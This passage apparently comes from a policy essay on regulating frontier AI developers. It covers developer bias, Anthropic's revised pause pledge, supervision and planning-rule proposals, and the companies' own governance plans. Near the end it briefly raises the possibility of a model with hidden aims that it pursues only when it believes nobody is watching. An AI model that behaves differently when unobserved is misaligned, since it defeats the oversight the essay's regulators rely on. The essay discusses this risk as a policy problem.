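Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping its pledge to pause: its thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could easily achieve the higher levels of safeguards alone. Only the first reason concerns how dangerous a model is, and it seems to call for more caution. If being too permissive does more harm than being too cautious, a developer that is less sure of the safe level should release less. Anthropic did this in individual cases, adding safeguards when it couldn't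 tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The third reason is stronger, since Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". But the pledge was meant for cases in which adequate safeguards were out of reach.

The argument about rivals is harder to dismiss, because the right decision for society can depend on what other developers have done. Suppose releasing a model would bring $500 million in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm. An unbiased developer would hold it back. If a rival has already released a similar model, much of the danger exists anyway, so a second release might add only $200 million in expected harm and $300 million in benefits. The unbiased developer would then release its model.

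However, if each of two developers expects the other to release, both will, and society gets $800 million in benefits and $1.2 billion in expected harm. Each release is defensible given the other, but the public would be better off with neither. This is a good argument for setting one limit for all developers rather than letting each decide when its rivals' conduct excuses a release. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

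A single revision is weak evidence of bias. Suppose an unbiased developer that learns something new is as likely to tighten a commitment as to loosen it, while a biased one loosens it four times out of five. If both kinds of developer are equally common, one loosening raises the chance that a developer is biased from 50% to 62%. Four in a row raise it to 87%, but two loosenings and two tightenings lower it to 29%.

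Counting revisions equally is too generous, though, because some commitments are far more burdensome than others. Anthropic found the burden of the protections it introduced in 2025 manageable, but warned that this might not remain true at higher levels. A moderately biased developer would keep the easy commitments and drop a burdensome one. Anthropic's conduct so far is therefore better evidence of how it will handle filters than of whether it would forgo a major release.

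When a developer revises a threshold, outsiders could learn more if it reported its test results against both the old threshold and the new one. Anthropic's August risk report includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may need to replace a threshold that its tests can't measure, but it may also want to replace one that its next model would cross. Both sets of results would help readers tell these cases apart.

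The strongest recent evidence against a large bias is from November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A developer that always wanted to go much further than the public would not do this voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, adds that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, although this is the company's own account. The pause covers general release, and Amodei still considers pausing development infeasible and undesirable. The pause also came while the White House was holding back models, so outsiders can't be sure how much revenue Anthropic gave up by waiting.

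This record suggests that developers' bias is modest when safeguards burden a developer little and larger when they would make it fall behind its rivals. A regulator that used a single average value for the bias, b, would give developers too little discretion over routine safeguards and too much over the decisions that matter most.

### Whether the regulator can keep to its limits

Regulators also have commitment problems. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, called for management standards, including risk management for the most capable models, but President Trump rescinded it. The next president can remove a limit that depends on an executive order, and a developer that expects the limit to disappear has less reason to base its plans on it.

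CAISI is in a weak position too. Third Way points out that developers submit models to it voluntarily and can stop at any time. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. CAISI's budget is 1.5% of that threshold. A regulator in this position may be unable to tell whether a developer has exceeded a limit, let alone stop it.

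A limit can also become ineffective without any change in the law. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power on each question, along with a smaller model, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, although the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. They also ask whether a developer should count failed training runs, or the computing power it uses to generate training data. Each answer gives developers a way to stay just below the threshold. A threshold based on a company's spending would need less frequent revision.

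Food safety shows how much expertise a regulator needs even when it has plenty of access. The US Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in every meat and poultry plant to oversee the hazard plans that the plants write. Coglianese and Lazer cite a government audit finding that inspectors could check whether a plant was following its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

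An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. But it would have to hire people who can judge those plans, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies.

### Who holds the leash

Coglianese and Crum argue most directly for letting developers manage their own risks under supervision. They argue that fixed rules, which they call "guardrails", suit AI poorly because it takes many forms and keeps changing. A film recommender, a chatbot and a driverless car can fail in different ways, and a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has listed. They would instead require each company to keep its AI on a "leash" by identifying how the system could cause harm, writing procedures to prevent it, testing the system, monitoring it in use and correcting what went wrong.

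For systems that are more dangerous or have a bad record, the proposal would let a regulator demand more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure or approval of the company's plan. Coglianese and Crum also accept fixed rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

This scheme relies on the company to restrain its own AI, so it works well if the company wants to do that. Coglianese and Crum recognise that companies may have the wrong goals, and they expect some to comply only superficially unless someone audits them. But they focus mostly on the variety of the technology, and much less on a company that understands the danger and wants to take more risk than the public would accept. Tightening requirements after bad behaviour deals with part of this problem, because it lets the regulator respond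 as it learns about the company's bias. This works for frequent, minor failures, but a regulator can't wait for a bad record when the first failure could be catastrophic.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than its models or their uses, because some dangers don't come from any one model. For example, a company might let a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They compare developers to banks, where a failure of internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They leave open how strict the rules should be. Delegation theory offers another reason for their approach, since the bias belongs to the company, and a regulator can learn about it by watching many of the company's decisions.

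*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* would give public officials discretion, with wide powers to gather information and decide what each developer must do. It argues that this is justified only if no other kind of regulation would work, supervision could succeed, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much power. It concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions. In the theory's terms, the decision would pass from the developer to an official who knows less but probably has a smaller bias. The pollution inspectors in Gujarat did well with such discretion, though they had much simpler things to judge.

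Commentators disagree mainly about whether anyone outside the companies could enforce the White House's voluntary agreement with developers. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the agreement in many ways a positive step but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, fears a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standards and audits.

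One compromise, used in finance, is an industry body that writes binding rules under government supervision, as FINRA does for American stockbrokers. An article in Lawfare proposes a similar body for AI, created by giving the Frontier Model Forum legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The Forum is an industry group to which every major developer except xAI belongs. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws a less hopeful lesson from finance and would give such bodies only a narrow role. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that their boards can come to care less about the public's priorities. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry ones, but the public members' own interests can shift.

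These proposals would all move some control away from the developer, and their merits depend on whether the new decision-maker has a smaller bias. An industry body whose members all want more permissive releases would share the developers' bias, but it could stop them from undercutting one another.

### What the companies ask for

The developers have published their own proposals. In November, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared those of five companies.

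| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block any that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment among the safeguards |
| OpenAI | A stronger CAISI would test models; no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a body that the industry funds and the government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
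| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator would license models and the data centres that train them | Tests as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review before release, but the government would receive partly trained models | No mention of external audits |

The developers differ widely for companies in the same business. Under Google's plan, an auditor would at first check that a developer had followed its own process, which does little good if the process is too permissive. Anthropic's random assignment of assessors resembles the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. The developers differ partly because they disagree about how much harm excessive caution does. A developer that thinks it does great harm will choose more permissive releases than the regulator wants, even if it cares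 about the public as much as the regulator does.

A company's proposal is weak evidence of its bias, because the company gives up little by publishing it. For example, Anthropic's published framework is much stricter than the draft bill it circulated privately in Congress, which would have required the government to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent. Support for strict rules can also be self-interested, since a rich company can afford a licence more easily than a small rival. Decisions that cost the company money, such as the pause in November, are better evidence.

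### Planning rules where firms are hardest to trust

Coglianese and Lazer recommend requiring firms to plan their own controls where the regulator can't easily measure results and firms differ too much to all use a standard technology. Delegation theory seems to support nearly the opposite approach, in which the regulator imposes a fixed rule when nobody can check what a firm knows and the firm is strongly biased. Frontier AI appears to meet both sets of conditions.

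Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that a firm's expertise is most valuable for finding hazards an inspector would miss, which are also the hazards the firm can most easily hide. They call the relationship between regulator and firm a principal-agent problem and analyse the firm's incentives separately.

The analysis distinguishes four cases, each of which calls for a different rule. The cases depend on whether the firm expects to gain more from planning than planning costs, and whether it would still want to carry out the plan once it knew the cost.

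| | Planning pays for the firm | Planning does not pay for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the plan pays | No rule needed | Require planning |
| Carrying out the plan does not pay | Require the firm to carry out its plan | Require both |

The successful state laws on toxic chemicals were based on the assumption that firms would profit from carrying out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most commonly profit from neither making a plan nor carrying it out, which is also the hardest case for a regulator because it must judge both the plan and the firm's conduct. A developer's filters against misuse may sometimes pay for themselves by protecting its reputation, but security against the most capable foreign intelligence services almost certainly does not.

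Forcing firms to act on what they find can discourage them from looking. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to gain $1 million, so it will spend up to $100,000 on planning. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a safeguard that costs the firm $2 million, and that the regulator would make the firm adopt it. Planning now has an expected value of minus $100,000, even before counting the cost of the planning, so the firm would rather not plan. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same objection to laws that apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, because such laws would give developers a reason not to investigate those properties. The regulator therefore has to require the investigation itself and specify enough of it that a developer can't satisfy the rule with easy tests.

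The two theories conflict less once the comparison accounts for bias. The variety that Coglianese and Lazer describe corresponds to the variance of θ, and full discretion works better than the best fixed rule when that variance is larger than b², the square of the firm's bias. Enough variety can therefore justify discretion even when the firm is noticeably biased. Difficulty in measuring results rules out a rule about results, but it is not a reason to trust the firm. The regulator must still choose between the firm's judgement and a cruder rule of its own.

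The argument from variety is weaker for frontier AI than Coglianese and Crum suggest, because they are writing about all of AI. Coglianese and Lazer use "variety" to mean differences between firms and changes over time. The chemical safety rules they studied covered more than 25,000 facilities, whereas a handful of frontier developers build broadly similar systems. The case for planning rules at the frontier therefore depends mostly on how fast the technology changes. Having so few developers also makes it practical to approve each plan in advance, which Coglianese and Lazer consider too expensive when there are many sites. They favour involving the regulator early where acceptable plans are hard to define beforehand and firms have reasons to obscure their data, and both conditions apply to frontier AI.

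The regulator can also divide the decision by setting the acceptable level of risk and letting the developer choose how to meet it, provided an outsider can measure the result. The Department of Agriculture did this for meat. Each plant wrote its own plan, but the department also tested for Salmonella and set limits on it. After the new system began, Salmonella fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. These figures only compare before and after, so other causes may have contributed. Food companies also have an unusually strong interest in keeping their customers safe. Still, Salmonella fell even though many of the plans were poor, and the department's own tests didn't depend on the plants' honesty.

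An AI regulator could similarly let a developer design its own filters but require that fewer than one in a thousand attempts by outside testers get past them. The developer's bias would then matter much less, because the developer could choose the method but not the standard. No comparable test exists yet for whether a model has hidden aims that it would pursue only when it believed nobody was watching. A regulator could inspect the developer's procedures and reasoning on that question, but it would still have to either accept the developer's judgement or set its own limit on what the model may do without human approval.
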